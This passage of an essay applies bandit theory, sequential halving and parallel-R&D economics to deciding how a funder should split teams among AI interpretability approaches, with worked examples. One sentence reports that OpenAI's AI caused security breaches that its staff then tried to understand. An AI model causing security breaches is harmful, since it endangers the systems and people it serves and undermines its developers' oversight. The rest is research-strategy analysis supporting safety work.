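Another option is to train models to be easier to understand. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have trained small models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and the model's circuits are easier to trace. Arb listed no separate agenda for this in 2025, but it cites a post called *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?* as a criticism of sparse coding.

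Learning theory approaches the problem by studying training. Its best-known programme uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies how many settings of a model's weights give nearly the same performance. Take a model with two weights, x and y, whose error is x² + y². The settings with an error below some small limit form a disc, and halving the limit halves its area. If the error is just x², y makes no difference, so the good settings form a strip, and halving the limit shrinks its area by only 29%. The area is proportional to the limit in the first case and to its square root in the second. The exponent of the limit, 1 or ½, is called the learning coefficient, and a lower value indicates a simpler solution. Researchers estimate it repeatedly during training and look for changes that show new structure forming.

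Timaeus is the group most closely associated with this programme, and Arb estimates that 10 to 50 people work on learning dynamics as a whole. In a field that small, a modest grant can increase the number of researchers substantially. If the funder's two exploratory teams had five people each, they would add 13% to the staff of sparse coding, a third to learning dynamics, or about 70% to parameter decomposition, using midpoint estimates.

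### Money, and the talks over Goodfire

Arb lists funders but not how much they spend. For sparse coding it gives "everyone, roughly", including the leading laboratories and the foundation Coefficient Giving, which also paid for the review. For learning dynamics it names Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, but no AI company. This suggests that learning dynamics would suffer more than sparse coding would if one or two philanthropic funders stopped funding it.

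The largest sum that anyone has publicly attached to interpretability is the more than $5 billion that OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire, a start-up whose investors include Anthropic. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times as their staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The Information also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI and was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, the 2020 study of circuits in a vision model.

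If each of the 659 people in Arb's count costs $500,000 a year in salary and overheads, $5 billion would pay all of them for 15 years. The comparison is loose, because a company's price depends on what buyers expect to earn from it and is a poor measure of its research spending. But it does show that a single corporate decision could involve more money than all the interpretability grants made in a year.

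An acquisition would not have changed the number of approaches, at least at first, but it would have reduced the number of organisations that decide independently which approaches to pursue. A planner may want to count those organisations too. For now, Goodfire will instead examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from the inside, as one of four outside groups named on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

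### Effort that public counts leave out

Arb used only public information, which it says mostly captures work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. This leaves out much of the work inside companies. For example, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, and published the method only afterwards. An outside funder who started a similar project in the meantime would have had no way of knowing that Anthropic was already using the method.

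Approaches with the same number of staff can also use very different amounts of computing power. Training a natural language autoencoder requires running reinforcement learning on a full copy of the model under study and most or part of another. For a leading commercial model, only its developer can do this. If ten approaches have equal staff, but one has half the computing budget and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number of approaches is 10 by staff and 3.6 by computing. Because AI agents now do part of the research, the computing figure may be the better guide to where effort goes.

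People who use several methods can also be counted more than once. Arb names Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, under five of the 14 agendas, and it lists one post about deception probes under three. Dividing each person's time among approaches so that the fractions add up to one would fix this, but nobody can do that from a list of publications.

The tools that researchers share provide more recent evidence. Neuronpedia (2026) is a public website for exploring the insides of models. Of six releases that it announced between May and early November 2026, three included natural language autoencoders, two featured the Jacobian lens and one added sparse autoencoders. Six announcements are a tiny sample, and they reflect what the site's partners chose to publish, but the new methods appeared in them months before an annual review could have covered them.

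A funder can fill in some of the rest by asking each team it supports how it divides its staff time and computing among approaches, including work it has no plans to publish. Companies may refuse to give totals, but some might give percentages, which the funder could weight by public estimates of each team's size.

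## How long to explore before committing

A funder who has found an approach with few people working on it still has to decide how long to try it. Bandit theory studies a simple version of this decision (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018, *Bandit Algorithms*). Someone has a fixed number of rounds, called the horizon, and picks one option in each.

For a research funder, an option is an approach and a round is a period of work, say six months. How much the funder should explore depends on whether it already has a method with a known success rate.

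### A known method against an untried one

Suppose the known method produces a useful result in 60% of periods. Nobody has tried the new method, so the funder treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before any trial, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

The solution works backwards from the deadline. With one period left, the funder has no time to use anything they learn, so they should stay with the known method, which has a 0.6 chance of success, compared with 0.5 for the new approach.

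With three periods left, suppose the funder tries the new method first. If it fails, the funder goes back to the known method and expects 1.2 successes from the last two periods. If it succeeds, the funder uses it again, with a 2/3 chance of success. For the last period, the funder keeps the new method after a second success (a 3/4 chance) and otherwise returns to the known one (0.6), which averages 0.7. The last two periods are then worth 0.667 + 0.7 = 1.367. The whole plan is worth

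0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783

expected successes, while the known method gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Trying the new method doesn't pay.

With four periods left, the same reasoning gives 2.067 for the three periods after a success and 1.8 for the three after a failure. The plan is now worth

0.5 + ½ × 2.067 + ½ × 1.8 = 2.433

against 2.4 for the known method, so the trial just pays. With ten periods left, the advantage grows to 6.37 against 6.

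Repeating the calculation for other success rates shows how good the known method must be before the trial stops being worthwhile:

| Periods left | The trial pays if the known method's success rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 70% |

Exploring is less worthwhile here when the horizon is short, because the first trial always lowers expected successes by 0.1 and only later periods can make up for that loss.

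The starting assumption has an even larger effect. Treating all success rates as equally likely is optimistic for a new research idea. If a funder instead started as though the method had already failed once, the method's initial estimated success rate would be 1/3, and the threshold with four periods left would fall from 62% to 42%.

Unlike the player in the bandit problem, a funder with eight teams can have one try the new method while the other seven continue with the known one, and all eight can then use the result. With two periods left, the trial still lowers the expected number of successes in the first period by 0.1. Half the time the trial succeeds, and all eight teams then switch to a method with a 2/3 chance of success, which adds an expected 0.53 successes in the last period. The expected net gain is 0.17, so the trial is worthwhile, though it wouldn't be for a single team. This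 assumes that the teams can switch immediately.

### Two untried methods

If neither method has a track record, the simplest plan is to explore and then commit. The funder gives each method m trials, then uses the remaining trials on the one with the better average result.

Let T be the horizon and D the true gap between the methods' average results. Measure results on a scale where the random variation between trials has a variance of 1. Exploring puts m trials into the worse method, and each one loses D, for a total of mD. There is also a risk of choosing wrongly. The difference between two averages of m trials has a variance of 2/m, and from this one can show that the worse method comes out ahead with a probability of at most e^(−mD²/4). A wrong choice then loses D in every remaining period, of which there are fewer than T. Altogether,

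expected loss ≤ mD + TD·e^(−mD²/4)

More trials raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when e^(mD²/4) = TD²/4, which gives

m = (4/D²) ln(TD²/4)

rounded up to a whole number. With D = 1, this means 7 trials of each method when the horizon is 20, so exploration takes 14 of the 20 periods.

The rule minimises an upper limit on the loss, however, and the limit is loose when the horizon is short. It charges a wrong choice for all T periods, although only T − 2m are left after exploring. If the variation follows a normal distribution, one can calculate the loss exactly and find the number of trials that really is best:

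| Horizon | Exploring under the rule | Share | Exploring that minimises the loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 26 | 26% | 14 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 46 | 5% | 28 | 3% |

With 20 periods, following the rule loses 7.2 on average, compared with 4.5 for the best plan and 10 for picking a method at random, so a funder should not take the 70% literally. But in both calculations, exploration takes up a larger share of a shorter horizon. The number of trials needed to tell two methods apart depends mainly on the gap and the noise, and it grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. With no safe method to fall back on, a funder who skips the trials also has an even chance of spending the whole period on the worse method.

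Two groups with the same deadline can need opposite advice. A funder who is satisfied with the record of sparse autoencoders, which goes back to 2023, has reason to refuse a late trial of something new. A team choosing between natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, both published in 2026, would do better to spend much of its time comparing them.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on the size of the gap, D. With 100 periods, it calls for 60 periods of exploring if D = 0.5 but none if D = 0.2, because the smaller gap isn't worth finding in that time. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that it is practically never reasonable to assume the gap is known. One remedy is to alternate between the methods until one leads by more than chance would explain.

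*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Lattimore and Kaufmann, 2016) proves that any plan with a separate exploring phase does worse than the best plans that can still switch back, whether or not the gap between the options' average payoffs is known. The proof assumes that nothing is lost by switching. A research team that changed method every month would lose more in retraining than it gained from the flexibility, so committing is easier to defend in research than in the setting the paper studies.

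### The Gittins index and a fixed end date

With many options, working backwards becomes impractical because the number of possible histories grows too fast. It would be much easier to score each approach only on its own record and always work on the one with the highest score. The mathematician John Gittins proved in 1979 that such a score exists for one version of the problem.

The Gittins index is the highest fee per round that a rational person would pay to use an option, given the freedom to stop at any time. As a formula, it is the largest value that any stopping rule can achieve for

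(expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted time until stopping)

"Discounted" means each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal under this discounting.

A constant yearly chance of the deadline arriving has the same effect as discounting. If the chance is 20%, a success planned for next year is worth 80% as much as one planned for this year. When a trial takes a year, an untried method with all success rates equally likely then has an index of about 0.64, so the funder should try it rather than a method that succeeds 60% of the time. If a year passes with no trial and the deadline has not arrived, the advice stays the same, because the expected time left has not changed. The index falls to about 0.56 if the yearly chance is 50% and rises to about 0.76 if it is 5%.

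This result doesn't hold when there is a fixed end date. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) introduces the index through a problem called Pandora's box, which also shows why the result fails. Someone pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps only the best prize. A foundation is in a similar position if it wants one good method and doesn't mind failures along the way. Suppose each box costs 1 to open. A risky box has a 20% chance of holding a prize of 10 and is otherwise empty. A safe box is equally likely to hold 4 or 6.

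A box's index is the value of the prize in hand that would make opening the box only just worthwhile. For the risky box, 0.2 × (10 − z) = 1 gives z = 5. For the safe box, 0.5 × (6 − z) = 1 gives z = 4. The risky box has the higher index, and opening it first is correct when there is time for both, with an expected result of 4.2 against 4.1 for starting with the safe box. If there is time for only one, the safe box is better, with an expected result of 4 against 1. The ranking by index is wrong in this case because it assumes the other box can still be opened afterwards.

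One version of the index accounts for the number of remaining rounds, but it isn't exactly optimal either. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with two rounds and two uncertain options. The first has an expected reward of 0, and the second is half as uncertain, measured by variance. The index favours the second once its expected reward passes 0.082, but choosing it first is optimal only above 0.116, so the index slightly undervalues learning about the more uncertain option.

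The index adds a bonus to an option's expected reward for the chance of learning something useful, and this bonus shrinks to zero as the end approaches. Lattimore found that the index and the optimal plan behaved almost identically in simulations with two options. A funder can use the same idea informally by giving untried approaches extra credit early and phasing it out on a schedule.

### Choosing among eight approaches by halving

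A funder who only needs the best possible method at the deadline is minimising simple regret. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) proposed sequential halving, now a standard method for this. The funder divides the exploration budget equally among several stages. In each stage, they test all remaining options equally, then drop the worse half.

This suits the funder from the earlier example, who has eight teams and two years. Suppose there are eight approaches to choose from:

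| Months | Approaches | Teams on each | Team-years on each in this stage | Total on each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7–12 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 13–18 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 19–24 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 |

The four approaches dropped first together use only two of the 16 team-years. The winner gets 7.5, nearly half. All the teams are busy throughout, but seven of the eight have to change approach at least once.

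Suppose one approach is better than the other seven by D = 1, meaning its lead is as large as the typical random variation in one team's six months of results. If the funder judges each stage on that stage's results alone, the best approach has an 82% chance of surviving the first cut, 88% the second and 92% the third. Overall, halving finds the best approach 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice and 63% for testing all eight equally for 18 months, so it is barely better than equal testing in this case.

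Halving does better than an equal split when most approaches are clearly poor and two are close. If the funder easily rules out the other six, each finalist gets seven half-years of a team's work instead of three. Using all of this evidence, the funder picks the better finalist 97% of the time, compared with 89% under an equal split. Lattimore and Szepesvári also say that halving helps most when the differences between the options are uneven.

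The published guarantee is no use at this scale. In their version, the probability of choosing wrongly is at most

3 log₂K × e^(−n / (16 H log₂K))

where K is the number of options, n is the number of trials, and H measures how hard the options are to tell apart. With eight approaches and the 24 half-year trials in the first three stages, the formula gives a limit above 1 in this example, which rules out nothing. Its value for a funder lies in the design of the schedule.

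Some searches can continue until they reach a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, but a funder with a deadline has to stop when time runs out. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the best option with a fixed budget is no harder than finding it with a fixed confidence, up to logarithmic factors. Theorists often ignore those factors because they grow slowly as problems get larger. But if they doubled or tripled the amount of work needed, that would be a serious problem for a funder who cannot hire many more teams.

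If the end date is uncertain, the funder can run a small tournament, then repeat it with twice the budget. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) recommends this doubling when nobody knows how much testing will be enough, because it uses at most twice the budget needed. The funder also has a provisional winner if the deadline comes early.

### Approaches that improve with effort

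In the standard bandit problem, each option's expected reward stays the same across trials, but a research approach usually gets better as people build tools and learn from mistakes. Rising bandits are a version of the problem in which each option's expected reward increases the more it is tried.

Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues studied how to find the best option on a fixed budget when options improve the more they are tried (*Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, 2023). They define the best option as the one that would perform best at the end if it had received the whole budget from the start. The best option can change with the budget, so the best research approach for a 2027 deadline may not be the best for a 2030 deadline.

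To see how this affects halving, suppose the funder measures each approach by the percentage of planted flaws it finds. After x team-years of work, a fast starter finds 60x/(x + 0.5) percent and a slow starter finds 100x/(x + 3) percent. The fast starter leads until 3.25 team-years, when the slow starter overtakes it.

At the first cut, each approach has had half a team-year of work. The fast starter finds 30% of flaws and the slow one 14%. If at least four of the eight approaches start fast, halving the field drops the slow one. The funder then ends the two years with a method that finds 56% of flaws, although the same amount of work on the slow starter would have produced one that finds 71%.

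Mussi and colleagues deal with this by making two estimates of each option's final performance. The pessimistic estimate assumes that it will not improve any further. The optimistic one assumes that it will keep improving at its recent rate until the end, which is the most it can do if returns diminish. Applied to the two approaches, with 7.5 team-years as the end point and a cap of 100%, the estimates are:

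| Team-years so far | Fast starter: pessimistic | Fast starter: optimistic | Slow starter: pessimistic | Slow starter: optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 90% | 33% | 100% |
| 3.5 | 53% | 60% | 54% | 82% |

A cautious funder would drop an approach only when its optimistic estimate falls below the leader's pessimistic one. Such a funder would keep both approaches after six months, when halving makes its largest cut. After 1.5 team-years, the slow starter is still behind but already has more room to improve.

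Extrapolating from growth magnifies measurement noise. Suppose each measurement is typically off by 5 percentage points and the funder estimates the growth rate from two measurements half a team-year apart. The estimated rate will typically be off by about 14 points per team-year. Over the six team-years that remain after the first 1.5, that error grows to about 85 points, much larger than the difference the funder is trying to detect.

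This is one reason rising bandits need so many trials. Mussi and colleagues' guarantee for their optimistic algorithm holds only if the budget is larger than (K − 1)³ rounds, and often much larger. For eight approaches (K = 8), that is more than 343 rounds, but the funder has only 32 half-years of a team's time. Mussi and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that rejects options one at a time, and showed that every method needs some minimum budget.

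Their theory also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each additional trial brings no more improvement than the one before, but research doesn't always work like that. Anthropic's team spent significant time trying to build models without superposition before it obtained readable features from sparse autoencoders in October 2023. A funder extrapolating from the team's usable results at the start of that year would probably have predicted very little progress.

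The practical answer is to start with fewer approaches and make the first cut later. With two teams on each of four approaches, each approach has had 1.5 team-years of work after nine months. If the funder then recognises the slow starter's potential and puts all eight teams on it, it ends with 11.5 team-years and finds 79% of flaws. But if the funder chose those four at random from the eight approaches, the slow starter had only an even chance of being included. The funder could instead keep the original schedule and exempt one approach from the first cut, chosen by someone who can explain why it needs longer.

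Unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, exploring here also leaves the best method less developed, because work on the other methods doesn't improve it. Spending all 16 team-years on the slow starter from the beginning would have produced a method that finds 84% of flaws. Even a perfect search would produce one that finds fewer.

### Late and noisy results

Some delay in reporting results does little harm, because halving needs them only at the end of each stage. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) finds that under practical conditions halving can work just as well when results arrive in batches.

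A delay is worse when it continues past the decision. If an outside group needs three months to check a team's work, then at the end of a six-month stage the funder has verified results only from the first half. In the final between two approaches with D = 1, this cuts the chance of choosing correctly from 92% to 84% if the funder uses only that stage's evidence. Waiting three months for the rest would solve the problem but use up half of the last stage. A quicker test, planned before the stage begins, is often better even if it is somewhat less accurate.

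Approaches also differ in how noisy their results are. A probe's accuracy on labeled messages is easy to measure, while two experts may disagree about whether an explanation of a circuit is correct. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends halving to such cases. Equal testing fails because the error of an average depends on the variance divided by the number of trials. An approach whose results have twice the standard deviation of another's needs four times as many trials for an equally precise estimate.

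A funder who gives both approaches the same time will tend to overrate or underrate the one with noisier results, depending on luck. Since the funder can seldom quadruple that approach's staff, it makes more sense to reduce the noise, for instance by having several people score the same explanations without knowing which team wrote them.

### More approaches than anyone can try

Eight teams can't test 30 approaches properly. If each team took four in the first six months, it would have about six weeks for each, which is too short for an approach that develops slowly to produce results.

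In that position, looking for a good approach is more realistic than looking for the best one. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) analyses halving by this standard, counting the result as a success if the chosen option is close enough to the best. If one approach in ten is good enough, eight chosen at random will include at least one of these 57% of the time, and 16 will include one 81% of the time. The funder still has to recognise it, though, and with 16 approaches there is half as much time to test each.

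A funder can improve these odds without running more trials by choosing which approaches to test. If expert judgement raises the share of good approaches among the candidates from one in ten to one in five, eight trials have an 83% chance of including at least one good one, slightly better than testing 16 at random. The gain depends on the experts being right, and experts who all work on the dominant method may leave out the approaches the funder wanted to explore.

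### Lessons shared between approaches

In interpretability, trying one option can give information about others, contrary to what the standard theory assumes. Seven of the 14 agendas in Arb Research's count depend heavily on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions, so a result in one of them is evidence about all seven.

Suppose this assumption has a 70% chance of being good enough for safety work. If it is, each approach that relies on it has a 50% chance of succeeding, and if it isn't, none will. Before any are tried, each has a 35% chance. If the first one succeeds, the chance for each of the others rises to 50%. If it fails, their chance falls to 27%, and after a second failure to 18%.

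This makes it wasteful to start with eight approaches from the same family. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) proposes sorting related options into blocks, eliminating the blocks one after another, and choosing the best option from the last block. The 14 agendas form about six groups with different assumptions. A funder could put one team on each group and the remaining two teams on other approaches in the largest group, because a single failure there would be weak grounds for dropping the rest of the group.

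Teams also pass on tools, data and skills that may still be useful after their own approach fails. For example, several of the people who built natural language autoencoders had also worked on activation oracles. A funder should therefore count part of a failed trial's cost as an investment in other approaches, if the team publishes what it built and explains why the approach failed.

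## How many approaches to back at once

The halving schedule started with one team on each of eight approaches because the funder knew nothing about them. Most funders know a little more. They may think the dominant method has an even chance of working and each alternative has a much smaller chance, and they have to decide how many alternatives should have a team at the same time.

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, studied this problem in the 1950s. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the technical advance is large, when it is very uncertain which option is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

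Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of revealing an easy design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, and a 60% chance of revealing a hard one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force then completes an easy design if it has found one.

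| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three in succession | $80 million | 66 months |

A second prototype costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding an easy design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million later on average. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper and faster than one. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, which made building three at once the best choice.

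Scherer added the last row. Nelson had not considered building one prototype and starting another only if the first design turned out to be hard. That plan is the cheapest, but it takes 19 months longer than building three at once. Building three at once is worth the extra cost if each month saved is worth more than about $540,000.

A deadline two years away may leave time to try approaches in two rounds, but little time for more. In Scherer's simulations of projects that were very unlikely to succeed, splitting the trials into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, and further rounds added little.

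### When one success is enough

Suppose a funder backs n approaches, each with a chance p of success, and one success solves the problem. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) sets out the assumptions behind this formula: every approach has the same chance of success, one approach's result doesn't affect the others' chances, and a second success adds nothing.

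| Chance of each approach | 1 approach | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |

The last approach added matters only if all the others fail, so with n approaches that each have an independent chance p of working, it raises the overall chance of success by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Scherer's rule is to keep adding approaches as long as this gain, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of one more. If each approach has a 20% chance and success is worth 20 times the cost of an approach, the funder should back seven, or 14 if success is worth 100 times the cost.

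Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that RAND's researchers concluded that the benefit of additional trials falls quickly after the third or fourth. That fits the bottom row of the table, where a fourth approach adds only six percentage points, but not the top row, where the fourth adds 4.3 points and the first added five. It therefore makes sense to back more approaches when each is unlikely to succeed, provided that each takes few resources. According to Scherer, DuPont made 81 compounds in 1934 during the search that led to nylon and took only five of them into further experiments.

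### Why a wide spread of outcomes helps

Some approaches succeed partly, so a funder may care about the quality of the best result. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models the social benefit of two research projects as max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the quality of their results. The weaker result adds nothing because everybody can use the better one.

This makes variance useful. Suppose one kind of project is equally likely to have any quality between 4 and 5, and another kind any quality between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5, but the better of two projects averages 4.67 for the narrow kind and 5 for the wide kind, because a funder can ignore the worse result.

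The standard rule for financial portfolios instead favours a high average return and low variance, because an investor receives the combined return on everything in the portfolio, including the losses. Applied to research, this rule can reject the most valuable projects. Suppose a safe approach always produces a method that finds 50% of a model's planted flaws. A risky one has a 30% chance of finding 90% of them and otherwise finds 10%, for an average of 34%. The financial rule would give the risky approach no money, because its average is lower and its variance is higher.

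If the funder backs four safe approaches, the best method finds 50% of flaws. If it backs one safe approach and three independent risky ones, there is a 66% chance that at least one of the risky ones succeeds. The best method then finds 76% of flaws on average. The safe approach is still useful because it limits the loss if all three risky ones fail.

The financial rule is right about correlation, though. Suppose results follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every pair of approaches has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 or more. The expected quality of the best result is then

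μ + kσ√(1 − ρ)

where k is 0.56 for two approaches, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. With eight independent approaches, one extra point of standard deviation is worth as much as 1.42 extra points of average quality. A correlation of 0.75 halves that benefit, because approaches that succeed and fail together give the funder less to choose from.

The assumption that only the best result counts doesn't always hold in interpretability. If one method catches 60% of flaws and another catches 50%, and their misses are unrelated, a company that uses both will catch 80%. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when additional successes have value. A failure can also do harm, for instance if a company trusts a method that wrongly clears a dangerous model. The funder must then consider the bad results too, which makes high-variance approaches less attractive.

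### Splitting eight teams

The tenth team on an approach usually adds less than the first, but a well-established method may have more room for additional staff than a new idea does.

Suppose that n teams working on the dominant method until the deadline succeed with probability

0.5(1 − e^(−n/3))

and that n teams on any of four alternatives succeed with probability

0.2(1 − e^(−n))

The dominant method can therefore never have more than a 50% chance of success, however many teams join it, and an alternative can never have more than 20%. One team gives an alternative a 13% chance, which is most of its maximum. On the dominant method, one team gives a 14% chance, four give 37% and eight give 47%.

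The funder has eight teams and, for now, the approaches succeed or fail independently:

| Teams on the dominant method | Teams on the alternatives | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 47% |
| 7 | 1 | 52% |
| 6 | 1, 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 62% |
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 53% |

The best split puts half the teams on the dominant method and one on each alternative. Moving the eighth team off the dominant method lowers that method's chance of success by only 1.4 percentage points. The dominant method fails more than half the time, and when it does, that team has a 13% chance of saving the programme by working on an alternative.

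These numbers are invented, but the best split stays the same even if the alternatives can reach only 10%. The overall chance then falls to 51%. Moving a first team from the dominant method to the best alternative improves the overall chance as long as that alternative's limit is above about 4%. If the dominant method is much better than assumed, with a limit of 90%, all eight teams should work on it, but moving one away lowers the overall chance by only a tenth of a percentage point.

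The example also treats these eight teams as the whole field. If other organisations already pay for several teams on the dominant method, the funder should assign fewer of its own teams to that method. It can't count on researchers to correct the balance themselves, because competing teams tend to choose projects that are too similar, as Dasgupta and Maskin show.

### When concentration wins

The calculation so far assumes that the approaches fail independently. In interpretability many don't, because they share the assumption that concepts are directions.

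Suppose all five approaches in the example share such a premise, which has a 70% chance of being true, and all five fail if it is false. To keep each approach's overall chance of success the same as before, we divide that chance by 0.7 to get its chance if the premise is true. For the split that was best before, this raises the dominant method from 37% to 53% and each alternative from 13% to 18%. At least one then succeeds 79% of the time if the premise is true, or 55% of the time overall. Diversifying still beats the 47% from concentration, but its advantage is half what it was.

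If the premise has only a 50% chance of being true, splitting the teams gives a 46% chance of success and concentrating them gives 47%. In that case, the dominant method is certain to work if the premise is true and enough teams join it. The alternatives offer no protection if the premise is false.

Now suppose one of the four alternatives doesn't depend on the doubtful premise. Parameter decomposition, which takes apart a network's weights, might be one such approach. The best plan is then to put six teams on the dominant method and two on the independent alternative, which gives a 53% chance of success. The other three alternatives get nothing, although each is just as promising on its own. A funder who wants to diversify should therefore ask what would make the dominant method fail and look for approaches that would still work in that case.

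The formula is also unreliable for very small projects. Under the formula, one team achieves most of an alternative's potential, but some research achieves nothing below a certain size. For instance, half the computing power needed for a natural language autoencoder on a large model wouldn't produce half the result.

The next table shows how a minimum size changes the answer. Any approach with fewer teams than the minimum has no chance of success.

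| Assumption | All eight on the dominant method | Four there, one on each alternative | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no minimum | 47% | 63% | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 (63%) |
| Shared premise, 70% likely | 47% | 55% | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 (55%) |
| Shared premise, 50% likely | 47% | 46% | All eight (47%) |
| Minimum of two teams | 47% | 37% | 2, 2, 2, 2 (57%) |
| Minimum of four teams | 47% | 37% | 4, 4 (49%) |
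| Minimum of five teams | 47% | 0% | All eight (47%) |
| Minimum of four, shared premise 70% likely | 47% | 37% | All eight (47%) |

When an approach needs at least two teams to produce anything, giving every alternative one team is the worst plan in that row, because half the teams produce nothing. The funder should back fewer alternatives and give each at least two teams. Four approaches with two teams each do best, at 57.2%, but four teams on the dominant method and two on each of two alternatives do almost as well, at 56.8%.

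A minimum of four teams and a premise that is 70% likely together make concentration best, but neither is enough on its own. Dasgupta and Maskin make the general point that society should pursue only one project if increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

A funder can sometimes support an approach that is too large for its own budget by sharing the cost with another funder. It can also choose alternatives that small teams can test on small models. Before doing either, it should ask researchers who have built something similar how many people and how much computing power they needed to get a first result.

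### Which approach to try first

When there are more promising approaches than teams, the funder needs an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gave the full solution to the Pandora's box problem, in which the searcher pays for each look and keeps only the best result. If an option costs c to investigate and yields an uncertain reward x without delay, its index, which Weitzman calls the reservation price, is the number z for which

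c = expected value of max(x − z, 0)

The searcher investigates the option with the highest reservation price next, and stops once the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option.

The formula is simpler if an option either succeeds, with probability p and reward R, or yields nothing. Then z = R − c/p. Suppose a working method is worth 100 team-months to the funder, whichever approach produces it:

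| Approach | Cost in team-months | Chance of success | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50% | 40 |
| B | 5 | 20% | 75 |
| C | 4 | 10% | 60 |

The funder should try B, then C, then A, and stop at the first success. This takes 29.8 team-months on average, compared with 34.1 for trying A first and then B and C. Both orders have a 64% chance of finding a working method. A is the most likely to succeed, but it comes last because it takes more work than B or C, and a success with either would make it unnecessary.

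Weitzman's own example shows how counterintuitive the best order can be. A company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Researching alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega alone, and alpha is also cheaper, faster and less risky. Yet the company should research omega first, because that order has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

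Omega goes first because it has a small chance of producing a result so good that the company can stop looking. Its reservation price is 58.0, compared with 55.8 for alpha. Results below the reservation price don't affect the ranking, so a terrible worst case doesn't lower a long shot's rank. But choosing the right order improves the outcome by less than 1% here, so a funder shouldn't spend much time perfecting it.

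The rule also has limits that matter in interpretability. Weitzman assumes that the searcher investigates one option at a time and has no deadline. A deadline can reverse the order in which options should be tried, as with the two boxes earlier. He also assumes that the options are independent, and thinks it plausible that when they are related, the searcher should start with one whose result is informative about many others. Finally, if a project can produce benefits while the search continues, as it can for a company that needs to monitor its models now, it can make sense to begin with something cheap and modest, even if it is unlikely to turn out best.

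*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) changes one more assumption by letting the searcher adopt an option without investigating it. This saves effort but risks a disappointing result, and having this choice can change the best order of investigation and when to stop. Companies do something similar when they adopt a safety method because it looks promising.

### The Manhattan Project

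The American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is the standard case of parallel research against a deadline. Its leaders feared that Germany would build one first. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, an element scientists had discovered only in 1941.

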